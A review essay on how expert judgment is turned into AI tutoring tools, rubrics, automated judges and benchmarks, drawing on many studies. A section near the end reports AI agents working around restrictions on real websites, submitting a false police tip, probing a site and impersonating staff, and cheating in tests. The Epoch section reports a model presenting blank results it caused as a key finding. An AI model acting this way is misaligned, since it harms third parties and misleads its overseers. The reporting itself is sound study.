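When given a teacher's decisions, GPT-4 closed more than half the distance to the teachers. Wang and colleagues call this a 76% improvement, but percentages mean little on a scale where zero is a novice's reply. GPT-4 did about as well when it made its own choices, so it had lacked a reminder of which decisions to make. GPT-3.5 did slightly worse with its own choices than with no menus, because it nearly always chose to correct the mistake directly.

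These scores measure teachers' opinions, but a later trial tested whether children learned more. In *Tutor CoPilot*, Wang, Ribeiro and colleagues (2024) built the decision model into a tool for human tutors. When a child made a mistake, the tutor could press a button to see three suggested replies, then edit one, ask for new ones or choose a different strategy. The researchers randomly gave 388 tutors access to the tool and compared them with 395 who worked as usual. The tutors taught 1,013 pupils over about seven weeks in 2024.

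The main outcome was the exit ticket, a short test that pupils had to pass before they could start the next lesson.

| Tutors | Exit tickets passed without the tool | With access to the tool |
|---|---|---|
| All | 62% | 66% |
| Lower-rated | 56% | 65% |
| Less experienced | 61% | 68% |

Tutors did not use the tool in every session. The researchers estimate that using it raised the pass rate by 14 percentage points, which implies that tutors used it in about three sessions out of ten. Tutors with access asked children to explain their thinking about 10% more often, while those without it gave generic encouragement more often. The tool cost about $20 per tutor per year.

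This is much stronger evidence than ratings, because it comes from a randomised trial and measures what pupils could do. But passing a test at the end of a lesson is easier than remembering the method later, and the researchers found no significant gain in end-of-year test scores. The trial was poorly suited to detecting one, because most pupils alternated between tutors with the tool and tutors without it.

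The trial also can't show how much the teachers' interviews contributed. The comparison group had no AI tool, so a button connected to an ordinary language model might have produced much of the same benefit. The tutors with the tool also had some extra training, although Wang, Ribeiro and colleagues think its effect was small. A third group given suggestions from a model that had never seen the teachers' decisions would have settled the question.

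### Guidance inferred from the teachers' replies

Cho and colleagues took 320 of Wang and colleagues' chats, each with the novice's reply and an experienced teacher's alternative, and asked GPT-4o to extract from them how the teachers think. It wrote eight steps for the tutor to follow: identify the mistake, acknowledge the child's effort, clarify the concept, ask probing questions, give an example, encourage another attempt, check understanding and finish with praise.

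The researchers also had GPT-4o write guidance with exactly three steps based on the chats, and guidance based only on its general knowledge. They compared all three versions with the interview-based model in two tests. In the first, GPT-4o used the guidance to reply to mistakes in 122 new chats. In the second, people with no experience of tutoring maths read the guidance and three examples, then wrote five replies each. Each group had between 85 and 99 people. GPT-4o scored all the replies from 0 to 10.

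| Source of guidance | AI replies: gain over no guidance | Novices: reduction in the gap with teachers |
|---|---|---|
| Interviews with teachers | 0.47 | 0.41 |
| GPT-4o's general knowledge | 0.43 | 0.36 |
| Chats, limited to three steps | 0.62 | 0.38 |
| Chats, any format | 0.72 | 0.93 |

The eight-step guidance beat the interview-based model by 0.246 points for AI replies and 0.517 points for novices. Both differences are statistically significant, and the advantage for AI replies held with newer models from other companies. An older, weaker model, Claude 3 Haiku, could not extract useful guidance from the chats.

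Cho and colleagues interpret the result as confirming Polanyi's view that people know more than they can tell. But the advantage was clearest in scores for caring. Among novices, the eight-step guidance raised these scores by 0.82 points more than the interview-based model did, while the difference in usefulness was not significant. For AI replies, the difference in usefulness was 0.17, just short of significance.

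The likely reason is that the second of the eight steps tells the tutor to begin by acknowledging the child's effort. About 60% of the replies from novices who received this guidance opened with something like "Great job" or "Good try". In the interview-based model, encouragement is one option on each of two long lists. The teachers' replies were probably warm partly because Wang and colleagues had asked the teachers to make the novices' replies more useful and caring, so what GPT-4o inferred from them may reflect that instruction as well as the teachers' skill.

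It is also unclear whether this kind of warmth is good tutoring. The Tutor CoPilot paper classifies "That's a good try!" as a low-quality strategy because it contains nothing specific about the child's attempt. Tutors with access to the tool used such phrases less, and their pupils passed more exit tickets. A kind opening does no harm if useful guidance follows, but a scorer that rewards the opening will overstate how much the tutoring has improved.

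Cho and colleagues checked the automated scores against those of eight experienced human tutors on 40 replies. The rank correlation was 0.79 for caring but only 0.54 for usefulness, so the scorer was less dependable on the more important criterion. The scores for the teachers' own replies are another reason for doubt, because they imply that the experienced teachers were only 0.04 points better than GPT-4o with no guidance, whereas the teachers who rated replies in the earlier study saw a wide gap between experts and GPT-4. GPT-4o may have been better at tutoring than GPT-4, but Cho and colleagues had also changed the definition of usefulness to favour replies that did not give away the answer, a rule the teachers had not been told to follow.

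Guidance that GPT-4o wrote without data from experts matched the interview-based model in both tests, so several months of work with teachers added nothing that this scorer could detect. General tips from a college web page for tutors came close to the eight-step guidance overall but produced less useful replies.

The two kinds of guidance differed in form as well as source. Wang and colleagues wrote lists of options for classifying decisions, while GPT-4o wrote instructions that a novice could follow in order. Someone could rewrite the interview findings as eight instructions and repeat the test. Until then, the study is good evidence that a model can write helpful guidance from examples of expert work, but weak evidence that it can explain what experts do better than the experts can.

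### Inferring a rubric from finished documents

Wang, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *FinProBench*, also tried to infer standards for evaluating work, using 1,723 documents that people in 57 financial occupations in China had produced in their jobs, such as research reports and compliance analyses. For each occupation, a language model lists the professional features of each document, keeps those that appear in at least 60% of the documents, and turns them into scoring criteria. This could save experts a lot of time, because writing rubrics by hand is slow and most of the criteria carry over between tasks in the same occupation.

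To test the method, the researchers extracted standards from other documents of the same types and checked how many of those standards each rubric covered. They compared their rubrics with rubrics a language model wrote from the task description alone.

| Occupations | Rubric from documents | Rubric from task description |
|---|---|---|
| 30 conventional | 90.7% | 89.2% |
| 27 specialised | 99.1% | 78.0% |

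The conventional occupations produce documents that are common on the public internet, so a language model's training data already includes many examples of them. The specialised ones use regulatory formats or an institution's own conventions. The large difference in the specialised occupations supports the idea that how much a developer has to collect depends on how much of a job's practice people have published.

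But the 99.1% figure measures coverage. Features common in one set of documents were also common in another set of the same type, which would be true even if all the documents were mediocre. AI models extracted the standards and judged the work, and no independent practitioners checked the results. Four AI judges agreed well with each other (Fleiss' kappa of 0.76), but their agreement is evidence only of reliability.

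The researchers also used rubrics of this kind to compare professionals' documents with those of three AI agents on 20 tasks. The professionals averaged 73.7 out of 100 and the agents averaged between 69.6 and 70.3, with overlapping confidence intervals. The ranking is plausible, but the rubrics could favour the professionals by rewarding the conventions of their documents.

The 60% rule removes one person's quirks, which would have helped the builders of the Dipmeter Advisor, but it also removes good practices that are uncommon. Suppose a fifth of rebooking clerks are excellent, and 80% of them check the booking history first, compared with 30% of the others. Overall, 40% of clerks check it first, so the rule would drop the habit that distinguishes the best clerks. A rubric built this way describes normal professional work. To describe excellent work, its builders would have to know which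 documents were excellent and look for what set them apart, so they would face the criterion problem again.

### Work records and public writings

Some systems combine records of work with interviews. *KUPAS MASTER* (2026), a technical report from a Shanghai company and Tongji University, describes a platform that turns both into rules, warnings, unusual cases and step-by-step procedures for an AI agent. Its developers tested it with material from 20 practitioners in fields such as accounting, healthcare and mediation. On 177 questions, a language model averaged 70.63 out of 100 alone, 79.75 when it could search the original files, and 89.58 when it used the platform's processed version.

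The second comparison is the useful one because both systems drew on the same material. It suggests that organising experts' knowledge helps an agent apply it. However, an AI model did all the scoring, the company sells the platform, and the processed version won on 176 of 177 questions. That version may have been better almost every time, or the model may have consistently given its answers higher scores because they were structured. Practitioners could test this by scoring a sample of the answers without knowing which system had produced them. People had also verified only nine of the 818 items of extracted knowledge that had gone through the platform's automated review for eight practitioners.

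Experts' published work is easier to get than their files. *MIMEO* (Kassis, 2026) describes a tool that collects a named person's essays, talks and interviews and condenses them into a file for an AI agent. Kassis tested files about four experts and distinguished three ways such a file might help the agent, which are to recall what the expert has said, to sound like the expert, or to decide as the expert would.

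The file clearly helped with recall. With it, the agent answered all 20 questions about obscure statements, compared with no more than 10 without access to the sources. A simple keyword search of the same sources was enough to answer 15 to 17, so most of the benefit came from having access to the material. How much the agent sounded like the expert was harder to measure because the result depended on the judge. Two of four AI judges preferred answers based on the model's stereotype of the expert, and the other two had no clear preference.

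The tests of judgement were inconclusive because the agent was already so good at the tasks that even a perfect record of an expert's judgement could hardly have improved its score. In one test, the agent had to find problems that Kassis had planted in engineering tasks, and it found 94% to 97% of them in every condition, including the one with no file. In the other, it had to apply the experts' principles to 16 new situations, and it scored 94% to 100% in every condition.

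Kassis recommends testing decisions where the expert disagrees with the model's default choice. The airline could use calls like the one about the moved flight, where a competent reading of the fare rules gives the wrong answer. If the agent opens the booking history only when it has the experts' guidance, the guidance has changed its judgement.

### What behaviour leaves out

Records of expert work rarely include the options the expert rejected. The log of the call about the moved flight shows that the clerk opened the booking history and offered two flights, but not whether the clerk considered waiving the fee and decided against it. An agent that learns from the log can't distinguish an option that experts consider dangerous from one that never occurred to them. The KUPAS MASTER developers found that routine records also omit intermediate decisions and the conditions that made an action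 succeed, and that rare but serious failures may be known only through conversation.

The same behaviour can also have more than one possible reason. The teachers who worked with Wang and colleagues sometimes asked a question to hint at a mistake and sometimes to find out what the child had misunderstood. The words could be identical, but what the tutor should do next depends on the reason for asking. Likewise, prescription records would show that doctors almost never give young children tetracycline, but not why.

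An analyst can separate some of the possible reasons for an expert's action by changing one cue at a time. Suppose clerks nearly always opened the booking history when a passenger mentioned the wrong arrival time, but all these calls came just after a new timetable. The records wouldn't show whether the wrong time or the new timetable prompted the check. The analyst could ask the clerks to handle invented calls, some with the right time after a timetable change and others with the wrong time but no change. This works only for cues the analyst has thought of, but showing the clerks the inferred rule and asking when it would be wrong could reveal others.

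Shared bad habits are harder to detect, because more data from the same experts makes them look more like a standard. If most tutors give away answers after one failed attempt, the standard a model infers from their chats will include doing so. Comparing experts with novices helps only if the experts have lost the habit. Otherwise the developer needs data on outcomes. Wang, Ribeiro and colleagues tested the effect of offering a whole set of strategies, but they point out that the same tool could be used to test particular practices. For instance, a tutoring company could randomly vary whether the tool suggests a worked example or a question and see which leads more children to pass the exit ticket.

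## How is expert judgment turned into tests and automated judges for AI?

A randomised trial like Tutor CoPilot's can show which practices help children, but it takes months. So developers who want to know whether this week's version of an agent is better than last week's usually ask experts to judge its work. Experts' time is expensive, so many developers then build an automated judge to score new work as the experts would.

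Forum AI, a company that evaluates AI models, builds automated judges with a method it adapted from cognitive task analysis. *Distilling Expert Judgment at Scale* (Goldfarb, Hall and colleagues, 2026) describes the method and tests it on AI models' answers to questions about news and politics.

### From interviews to an automated judge

Forum AI starts by interviewing senior practitioners, including former intelligence directors, hospital leaders and financial executives. The interviewer shows them AI models' responses and asks what cues they noticed, what they compared the response with, and what would have changed their verdict. These questions resemble those used in the critical decision method, but they concern a finished piece of work instead of a decision the expert once made. The interviewer learns how experts judge an answer, which may differ from how they would write one.

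After several hundred hours of interviews, Goldfarb and colleagues report that experts from different professions tend to evaluate AI responses in a similar sequence. They decide what kind of response the question calls for, check how the model handled any assumptions in the question, look for signs of quality particular to the field, and then judge the response as a whole.

A small group of the company's own experts turns the transcripts into draft standards. Each standard has a rating scale and a space for the rater's reasons, and the group uses examples to revise it until outside experts can apply it consistently.

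Other experts, most of whom took no part in the interviews, then use the standards to label responses without seeing one another's labels. This is a good test of the written standards because these experts have only the text to go on, like the knowledge engineers who tried to design paper paths from the Pride document. When two of them disagree, a senior expert chooses the label. If they keep disagreeing about the same standard, the company rewrites it. Disagreements of principle go to a larger group, which votes if it can't agree. The labelled responses form a gold set, which is used to check an automated judge.

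A vote gives each response a single label even when experts disagree for good reasons, as the psychiatrists in Jafari and colleagues' study did. Goldfarb and colleagues acknowledge that this hides real ambiguity and plan to record it.

Engineers then build the judge. They use a language model only for the steps that need judgement and write ordinary program code for the rest, such as combining scores. They compare the judge's labels with the gold set, improve the judge on the standards where it agrees least, and repeat until it stops improving or agrees with the experts about as well as the experts agree with each other. The standards stay fixed during this stage, so nobody can raise the judge's score by changing what the labels mean. The engineers hold back some labelled responses for a final test.

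### How closely does the judge match the experts?

One of the company's judges sorts each source that a response cites into one of six types (primary, scholarly, think tank, journalistic, commercial or informal) and flags state-controlled outlets. It flags the Russian broadcaster RT but not the BBC, because the BBC is editorially independent.

Another judge decides whether a response is politically neutral. It follows a flowchart that starts with the type of question, because neutrality depends on what the user asked for. If the user asks for the case for one side, arguing that side counts as neutral and refusing does not. If a response fails, the judge also labels the direction of its political lean.

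The table compares two experts' agreement on the final test with the judge's F1 against the settled expert labels.

| Judgement | Experts' alpha (95% confidence interval) | Judge's F1 |
|---|---|---|
| Type of source | 0.83 (0.76 to 0.89) | 0.81 |
| State-controlled outlet | 0.69 (0.52 to 0.83) | 0.97 |
| Neutral or not | 0.72 (0.60 to 0.83) | 0.86 |
| Direction of political lean | 0.65 (0.51 to 0.78) | 0.79 |

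The company aimed for an alpha of at least 0.67 and an F1 above 0.70. The experts narrowly missed the target on political lean, and the intervals for state control and neutrality extend well below it.

The two columns are not comparable, so they don't show that the judge beats the experts at spotting state-controlled outlets. The F1 of 0.97 is an average weighted towards the more common class, outlets that no state controls. The judge's recall, averaged equally over the two classes, was 0.92. If it correctly identified nearly all the outlets that no state controls, it must have found only about 85% of the state-controlled ones.

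Sorting sources is also a narrow task, and much of it is a matter of public record. Judging neutrality is closer to the kind of judgement that experts find hard to explain. Goldfarb and colleagues cite Kahneman and Klein to support relying on experts, but Kahneman and Klein's condition about feedback is hard to meet here because no later event shows an expert that a verdict on neutrality was wrong. The company's advisory board includes figures from both main US parties, which makes its standard easier for the public to accept. That is a reasonable aim for a test of neutrality, but public acceptance doesn't replace feedback on whether the experts' verdicts are right.

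### What did the interviews contribute?

Goldfarb and colleagues tested whether experts were needed by having two AI coding agents, Claude Code and Codex, build judges of source quality without them. Each agent received a minimal task description and some example responses with their citations, but no expert labels, and had one chance to revise its work. The table compares these judges with the expert-guided one. A rank correlation is 1 if two judges put items in the same order and 0 if their orders are unrelated.

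| Comparison with experts | Expert-guided judge | Codex alone | Claude Code alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ranking sources (rank correlation) | 0.76 | 0.59 | 0.27 |
| Spotting bad sources (Cohen's kappa) | 0.79 | 0.30 | 0.03 |
| Ranking whole responses (rank correlation) | 0.37 | 0.16 | 0.14 |
| Average error on whole responses (0–100 scale) | 12.8 | 27.6 | 28.9 |

The differences are large, but the coding agents had to guess what the experts meant by a bad source. In the kappa calculation, a source counted as bad if it was commercial, informal, state-controlled or writing outside its main area of competence. The low values show that the agents did not work out this definition on their own, but an agent that had been given it might have applied it well.

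The expert-guided judge drew on interviews, written standards and labelled examples, and Goldfarb and colleagues leave it to future work to separate their effects. Researchers could give a coding agent the written standards without the labels, or the labels without the standards. They could also replace the interviews with a guide to sources published by a newsroom or library. Goldfarb and colleagues conclude that prompt engineering alone cannot replace experts' reasoning, but they tried only a single revision without labels, which is a weak test of prompt engineering. They also compared the judges only on source quality, although interviews seem more likely to matter for neutrality.

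Even the expert-guided judge's ranking of whole responses correlated only 0.37 with the experts' ranking. This may be because a response's score is an average over its citations, and if most responses have similar averages, small errors can change their order. That would make the judge look worse than it is, but someone comparing two answers still couldn't rely on it to tell which was better sourced.

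All five researchers are affiliated with Forum AI, which has a commercial interest in showing that AI developers need expert-built judges. The company keeps its test questions secret so developers can't train models on them, but this secrecy also prevents outsiders from repeating the comparison.

### Three large benchmarks

Forum AI asks experts to agree on standards first. *GDPval* (Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues, 2025) avoided this step by having experts compare whole pieces of work. It is an OpenAI benchmark of 1,320 tasks from 44 occupations, based on real work by professionals with an average of 14 years' experience. For a public set of 220 tasks, other experts in the same occupation read the request, ranked two or more unlabelled results, and gave reasons for their rankings.

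Two experts agreed 71% of the time, and an automated grader agreed with experts 66% of the time. If each judgment was a choice between two results, chance would produce 50% agreement, and correcting for that gives kappas of 0.42 and 0.32. Some of the disagreement probably comes from results that were close in quality, and some may come from experts having different priorities, as when one accountant cares most about the calculations and another about the layout. The grader therefore agrees with experts nearly as often as a second expert does, but its judgment of any single comparison is unreliable.

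The best model in the 2025 GDPval results, Claude Opus 4.1, matched or beat the professional's work 47.6% of the time. Models have improved a great deal since then, but OpenAI did not report a GDPval result for GPT-6 Astra, according to an October 2026 EconoTimes article. A win rate also doesn't show whether work meets a minimum standard. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) instead used the standard that the research group Epoch AI sets for its employees, and none of the six models tested on the group's real tasks met it.

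GDPval leaves out tasks that need extensive tacit knowledge or communication with other people. Each prompt also gives the full context, and models did worse when given less of it. The benchmark therefore measures how well a model does a task that a professional has already specified, not how well it works out what needs doing.

HealthBench, which OpenAI also released in 2025, relies on written criteria. Physicians wrote rubrics for health conversations and weighted each criterion by importance. Tkachenko, Goh and colleagues (2026), in *Rubricon*, give the usual formula for scoring a response with such a rubric:

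score = sum of the weights of the criteria met / sum of all positive weights

Suppose a rubric for the call about the moved flight gives 5 points for opening the booking history, 3 for offering earlier flights and 1 for reading back the new times, and deducts 5 for promising a free change before checking. The second clerk scores 9 / 9, or 1. A clerk who promises the free change first and then does all three scores (9 − 5) / 9, or 0.44, although the passenger ends up with the same booking.

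Writing a rubric for every conversation takes a lot of physicians' time. Wei, Ying and colleagues (2026), in *OfficeTown*, reduced the experts' share of the work by having a language model draft the criteria. They used AI models to simulate organisations, such as a financial modelling firm, and turned some of the assignments the simulated staff gave each other into test tasks. Then 71 experts reviewed 1,051 candidate tasks and 32,274 criteria. The final benchmark has 406 tasks and 4,836 criteria.

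The experts recommended 3,842 changes to individual criteria, or about one for every eight they reviewed. The drafts may have been good, or the experts may have missed problems. Each expert reviewed at least 450 criteria on average, and a reviewer can easily approve a dozen plausible criteria without noticing that an important one is missing. After the review, the researchers changed some tasks and rubrics again without having people recheck them.

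An agent passes an OfficeTown task only if it meets every required criterion. The table also shows the average share of the rubric's weight that each model earned and how often it missed at least one requirement marked as critical.

| Model | Tasks passed | Average share of rubric weight | Tasks with a critical miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 74.4% | 88.4% | 20.8% |
| Grok-4.7 | 58.4% | 77.2% | 33.3% |
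| Claude Opus 5.5 | 50.7% | 67.5% | 41.4% |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 39.4% | 76.1% | 53.3% |

GPT-5.6 Terra earned more of the available weight on the experts' criteria than Claude Opus 5.5 but passed fewer tasks. The criteria don't determine which model an employer should choose. An employer might prefer Terra if it has staff to fix omissions, or Claude if it wants finished work.

Another model, GPT-5.5, scored the results. As Wei and colleagues point out, the experts reviewed the tasks and rubrics but not GPT-5.5's scores, so OfficeTown has no agreement rates to compare with GDPval's 71% and 66%. The researchers could measure agreement by having accountants and engineers score a few hundred of the same results.

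### Criteria that change as people read

Shreya Shankar and colleagues reported in 2024 that people revise their criteria as they see a model's outputs, and called this criteria drift. People need criteria to grade the outputs, but they also learn what their criteria should be by grading. Experts who write a rubric before seeing the work may therefore leave out criteria that matter to them. A supervisor at the airline might begin with "applies the fare rules correctly" and add "checks whether the airline has moved a flight" only after reading a transcript in which an agent applied the rules correctly but overcharged the passenger.

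D'Agapeyeff found that early versions of an expert system prompted new rules in the same way, so drift in the criteria is partly a way of eliciting tacit knowledge. However, it also means that the first and last outputs may be judged by different standards, and it lets developers keep adjusting the criteria until a favoured model does well. A sensible compromise is to let experts revise the criteria on one set of outputs, then fix the criteria and test on a new set, much as Forum AI does.

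*Key Considerations for Domain Expert Involvement in LLM Design and Evaluation* (Szymanski, Anuyah and colleagues, 2026) shows how practical constraints can limit this kind of revision. Szymanski spent 12 weeks in 2025 with a university team building a chatbot to advise teaching staff. The three developers drafted criteria from online guides, found them too generic, and held three 90-minute workshops with two teaching experts in each.

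The experts edited the draft criteria and then saw some of the chatbot's responses beside an automated judge's scores. They disagreed with some of the scores, so they clarified the wording of the criteria, adjusted the scales and added guidance. But they couldn't rerun the judge during the workshop to see whether a change had worked, and they made only minor edits. One expert suggested editing the criteria live and seeing how the scores changed. Another found it hard to remember that the group was evaluating the criteria rather than the chatbot.

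The team also asked experts to rate responses using the finished criteria, but this was so tedious that the developers took over. They believed they had learned in the workshops how experts would apply the criteria. They may have been right, but the team could have tested this by having both groups rate the same 50 responses. The developers then adjusted the judge's prompt until the judge's rankings were closer to the experts' ratings and their own, so the judge partly reflected the developers' idea of good teaching advice.

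The team's way of choosing criteria had another weakness. If nearly every response got a perfect score on a criterion, the technical lead thought the criterion might not matter, and the team tried one that separated the models better. This makes sense for choosing between two models, but it would remove many minimum standards. For example, almost every reply from an AI tutor would pass "does not insult the child", but a school would still want to know if the next version failed it.

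### Can a language model write the rubric?

If models could write good criteria themselves, developers would need much less of experts' time. *RubricBench* (Zhang, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) tested whether they can, using 1,147 pairs of responses to general requests, including coding and science questions. People had already chosen the better response in each pair. Annotators wrote a rubric for each request, usually with four to six yes-or-no criteria, before seeing the responses. The researchers favoured difficult pairs. In many of them, the worse response was longer, better formatted or more confident, so a judge that relied on appearances could score below the 50% expected from guessing.

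The table shows how often each model picked the better response.

| Judge | No rubric | Its own rubric | Human-written rubric |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o mini | 40.2% | 46.7% | 73.4% |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 38.8% | 57.8% | 84.9% |
| GPT-5.1 | 51.5% | 54.6% | 82.9% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 57.3% | 60.4% | 82.5% |

The seven models tested scored 22 to 28 percentage points higher with human-written rubrics than with their own. Having a model write more rubrics for the same request hardly helped, but Gemini 3 Flash reached 75.4% with only two of the human criteria and 85.3% with eight.

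In one example of what the models' rubrics missed, a user asked what the savings would be on "120000 for 30 year" without giving an interest rate. The human rubric required the response to ask for the rate. The AI-written rubric checked the arithmetic instead, so it favoured a response that assumed a rate of 3%. The first rebooking clerk made the same kind of mistake by working correctly from incomplete information.

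The researchers selected pairs that mislead judges, so the gap would probably be smaller for ordinary work. Newer models may also write better criteria than the models tested. In an analysis of five automatic methods, between 54% and 76% of the AI-written criteria matched nothing in the human rubrics. Zhang and colleagues call these hallucinations, but some may be sound criteria that the annotators left out.

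Tkachenko and colleagues tried to improve AI-written rubrics by testing each criterion on responses from a stronger and a weaker model. Their method, Rubricon, discards a criterion if the stronger model's pass rate is more than 10 percentage points below the weaker model's. It also looks for faults and omissions that the draft rubric would miss. On four benchmarks, the rank correlation between scores from these rubrics and from expert-written ones ranged from about 0.39 (HealthBench and a set of everyday consumer tasks) to 0.52 (a set of law and finance tasks). GPT-5.1 wrote the rubrics, so a current model might do better.

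Discarding criteria this way assumes the stronger model is better in every respect. Suppose the stronger model opens the booking history in only one in five calls, because it is confident about the fare rules, and the weaker model does so in one in three. The difference is 0.20 − 0.33 = −0.13, so Rubricon would drop the criterion that matters most. An expert reviewer could restore it, and Tkachenko and colleagues recommend that experts always review the rubrics.

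An imperfect rubric can still be useful for training. Training a small model with Rubricon's rubrics raised its score on the physicians' HealthBench criteria by about a fifth. But a rubric that improves a weak model on average may be too unreliable for deciding whether a particular agent is ready for use.

Good criteria don't guarantee good judging either. With human-written rubrics, the best judges in RubricBench still chose the wrong response about 15% of the time. In one case, the judge marked a response as lacking the complete piece of code the rubric required, but still chose it because it explained the problem better. Zhang and colleagues suggest separating mandatory requirements from desirable ones, as OfficeTown does with its critical criteria.

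### Is recognising good work easier than producing it?

Experts often couldn't supply all the rules that an expert system needed to produce good work. A rubric only has to help a judge recognise good work, so on this argument rubrics might succeed where those sets of rules failed.

Some evidence suggests that judging work is easier than doing it. A GDPval task takes a professional seven hours on average, while comparing the results takes a little over one. In RubricBench, two human criteria were enough to help a judge considerably, whereas MYCIN needed about 450 rules to advise on infections. Tkachenko and colleagues found that the expert-written answers in HealthBench do not score highly on its own expert-written rubrics. Physicians may be better at saying what an answer should contain than at writing one. Alternatively, the rubrics may reward thoroughness that a busy doctor would consider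 unnecessary, which would make them a poor description of good medical advice.

Rubrics compare less favourably with MYCIN's rules in how widely they can be reused. MYCIN applied its rules to every new patient, but a rubric written for one task usually helps with only that task. OfficeTown has 4,836 criteria for 406 tasks, more than ten times as many criteria as MYCIN had rules. The knowledge acquisition bottleneck returns as the work of writing a new rubric for each task, although inferring shared criteria from finished documents, as FinProBench did, may reduce that work.

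A general standard avoids this drawback, but it starts to look like a rule base. Forum AI's neutrality judge follows a flowchart with fixed branches, and its source judge combines labels with a fixed formula. The language model answers questions such as whether a premise is loaded, whereas MYCIN relied on a doctor to answer its questions. This is a real advance, but experts still had to specify the questions.

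The argument also conflates verdicts with rubrics, although only rubrics require experts to put what they recognise into words. A criterion such as "shows good judgement about fares" would help a judge as little as "determine how much you can push" helped a trainee surgeon. An agent trained on the criteria may also learn to satisfy their wording without doing the work well. GDPval's comparisons preserve more of what experts recognise, but each one takes an expert's time, and two experts disagree in more than a quarter of cases.

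Sometimes recognising good work is no easier than doing it. To find the first clerk's mistake, a supervisor has to think of opening the booking history, which was the difficult part of the clerk's job. An auditor may have to redo a calculation to check it.

So the argument is sound for experts' verdicts when the quality of the work is visible, but weaker for the rubrics they write. An airline could measure the difference by having supervisors rank 100 call transcripts, with the booking records attached, before they see a rubric. Where their rankings differ from the rubric's scores, an interviewer could ask the supervisors what they saw in that call.

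## What do standards drawn from human work miss in an AI agent?

A supervisor explaining what was good about a call will describe what separates one clerk from another. The supervisor won't mention that the clerk used the passenger's real booking instead of making one up, because employers can count on that from nearly every human clerk.

Most methods for identifying good work rely on contrast. The critical incident technique collects behaviour that stood out, and behavioural event interviews keep the competencies that separate two groups of people. Both miss a competence that nearly everyone has. Suppose 1% of clerks sometimes invent a fare rule instead of looking it up. A group of 12, the median size in McClelland's comparisons, would include none of these clerks 89% of the time. Even if it included one, that would be too few to establish a requirement.

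A standard that leaves out some competence does little harm when an airline hires a person, because the person already has it. An AI agent might know the fare rules better than any clerk and still lack something that no one thought to write down. MYCIN, for example, lacked common sense, and language models still have some gaps of this kind. *Fable 5.2 and Jagged AGI* (Mollick, 2026) says the remaining gaps are no longer mainly simple errors or hallucinations, which makes them harder to describe.

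When people write instructions, they also leave out the competence they assume everyone shares. Dong, Sampath and colleagues (*From Correctness to Collaboration*, 2025) studied 91 files of standing rules that software engineers at a large technology company had written for a coding agent. The engineers wrote at length about style, testing and workflow, but often did not mention that the code should work.

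Methods that look for common features are less likely to miss habits that nearly all professionals share. FinProBench keeps any feature found in 60% of documents, so it would retain such a habit if it showed in the documents. It could still miss a habit like checking every figure, because a report can look the same whether or not its author did so.

### Do tests designed for people work on AI models?

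A test samples a few skills, and the examiner infers the rest. A candidate who chooses sensible answers in a situational judgment test will probably also pick up the phone and admit when they haven't read an email. These inferences hold because such abilities tend to occur together in people, and they may fail for a model that acquired its abilities differently.

In *Do Personality Tests Generalize to Large Language Models?* (2023), Florian Dorner and colleagues tested whether personality scores mean the same thing for language models as for people. The models often agreed both that they were introverted and that they were extraverted. When prompted to play different personalities, they gave answers that did not separate into the five factors psychologists find in people. An extraversion score therefore did not mean the same thing for these models as it does for a person. Current models may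 answer more consistently, and a personality questionnaire is very different from a test of rebooking, but employers can run the same check on any test they borrow from human selection.

Job-like tests can mislead too. One benchmark was built on the assumption that anyone taking it would try, and agents that did nothing passed 38% of its airline tasks. Epoch AI's *how close is ai to taking my job* points out that GPT-5.2 reached parity with industry experts on GDPval while the economic effects of AI remained small. Part of that gap may come from companies being slow to change how they work, and part from what the tasks leave out.

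### False tips, impersonation and cheating

Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (October 2026) describes Claude models taking unintended actions on real websites, including some that belonged to US government agencies. In most cases, Claude worked around a restriction instead of stopping. Anthropic judged the impact minimal but suspended live internet access for all its internal evaluations. In one case, Fortune reported, Claude Haiku 4.5 submitted a false tip to a Philadelphia police site about unsolved murders. The tip ended up in spam, and the police called the two-month delay in detecting and reporting it "unacceptable".

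Epoch AI's *Our latest work* lists a similar report from November. In three incidents in October, agents in another company's alignment evaluation probed Epoch's website for weaknesses and impersonated staff, but they reached no private data.

No job analysis of web research would produce the requirement "do not send the police invented information about a murder". People do sometimes lie and impersonate one another, but employers rely on references, contracts, dismissal and the criminal law to deal with such conduct, so job descriptions omit it even where it varies between workers. An agent has no career to lose, so whoever specifies its role has to write down the requirements that these safeguards cover for people.

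Agents also differ widely in how often they break rules. The security company Gray Swan tested agents in 25 scenarios for its *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, published in December 2026. GPT-6.2 Astra cheated in 0.8% of runs, Claude Fable 5.2 in 4.1%, Grok 4.7 in 50.9% and Gemini 3.8 Flash in 62.8%. If clerks varied this much, people describing a good clerk would put honesty first. Contrasting performers can therefore reveal the missing competence, provided the analyst compares agents with other agents. The figures don't show that agents cheat more than employees would, because that would require testing people in the same scenarios.

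### Epoch AI's test of its own work

Epoch AI has tested models on its own staff's work in two rounds. In October 2026, it gave six models 11 tasks, from designing graphics to drafting short research articles (Mantell and Stewart, 2026, *The Epoch Brief*). The score is the share of rubric items that a model's work met, and only a score of 100% would mean the task could safely be handed to the model. The best two models, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, averaged 65% (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026, *We tried to automate Epoch*).

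In the second round, published in November, Hong found that Claude Fable 5.2 averaged 82% and GPT-6.2 Astra 65%, although the two models roughly tie on Epoch's index of benchmark results. No model met the employee standard, but two Claude models reached the level of a contractor in analysing a data centre.

Hong and colleagues note that a model scoring 65% may be meeting the easier items, so the score doesn't mean that the model is two-thirds of the way to doing the job. They add that Epoch would have rejected or sent back every one of these pieces of work if a person had submitted it. The average also excludes basic charts. Fable 5.1 could usually make an acceptable one on the first try, so the researchers removed that task from the test, and Epoch now partly automates it.

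Most of the faults were errors of judgement. In the November research tasks, models reused existing ideas, relied on first attempts and struggled to pick out the key findings. They also preferred their own output to better human work, which is a problem for anyone who plans to use a model as the judge. In October, GPT-6 Astra ran a pilot experiment on other models and set their token budget, the amount of text each could produce, so low that 22% of the runs returned no answer. It then presented the missing answers as a key finding about the models' abilities. Fable 5.1 had many examples of Epoch's graphics to follow but produced a chart too crowded to read easily.

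An automated judge with the criterion "states a key finding" might have passed the pilot experiment. An experienced researcher who saw that a fifth of the results were blank would first suspect the set-up, but might never think to put that check in a rubric. A careless student could make the same mistake, though, and a person applying an ordinary human standard did catch it. Epoch's results are therefore better evidence that models lack something good researchers have than that they lack something every researcher has.

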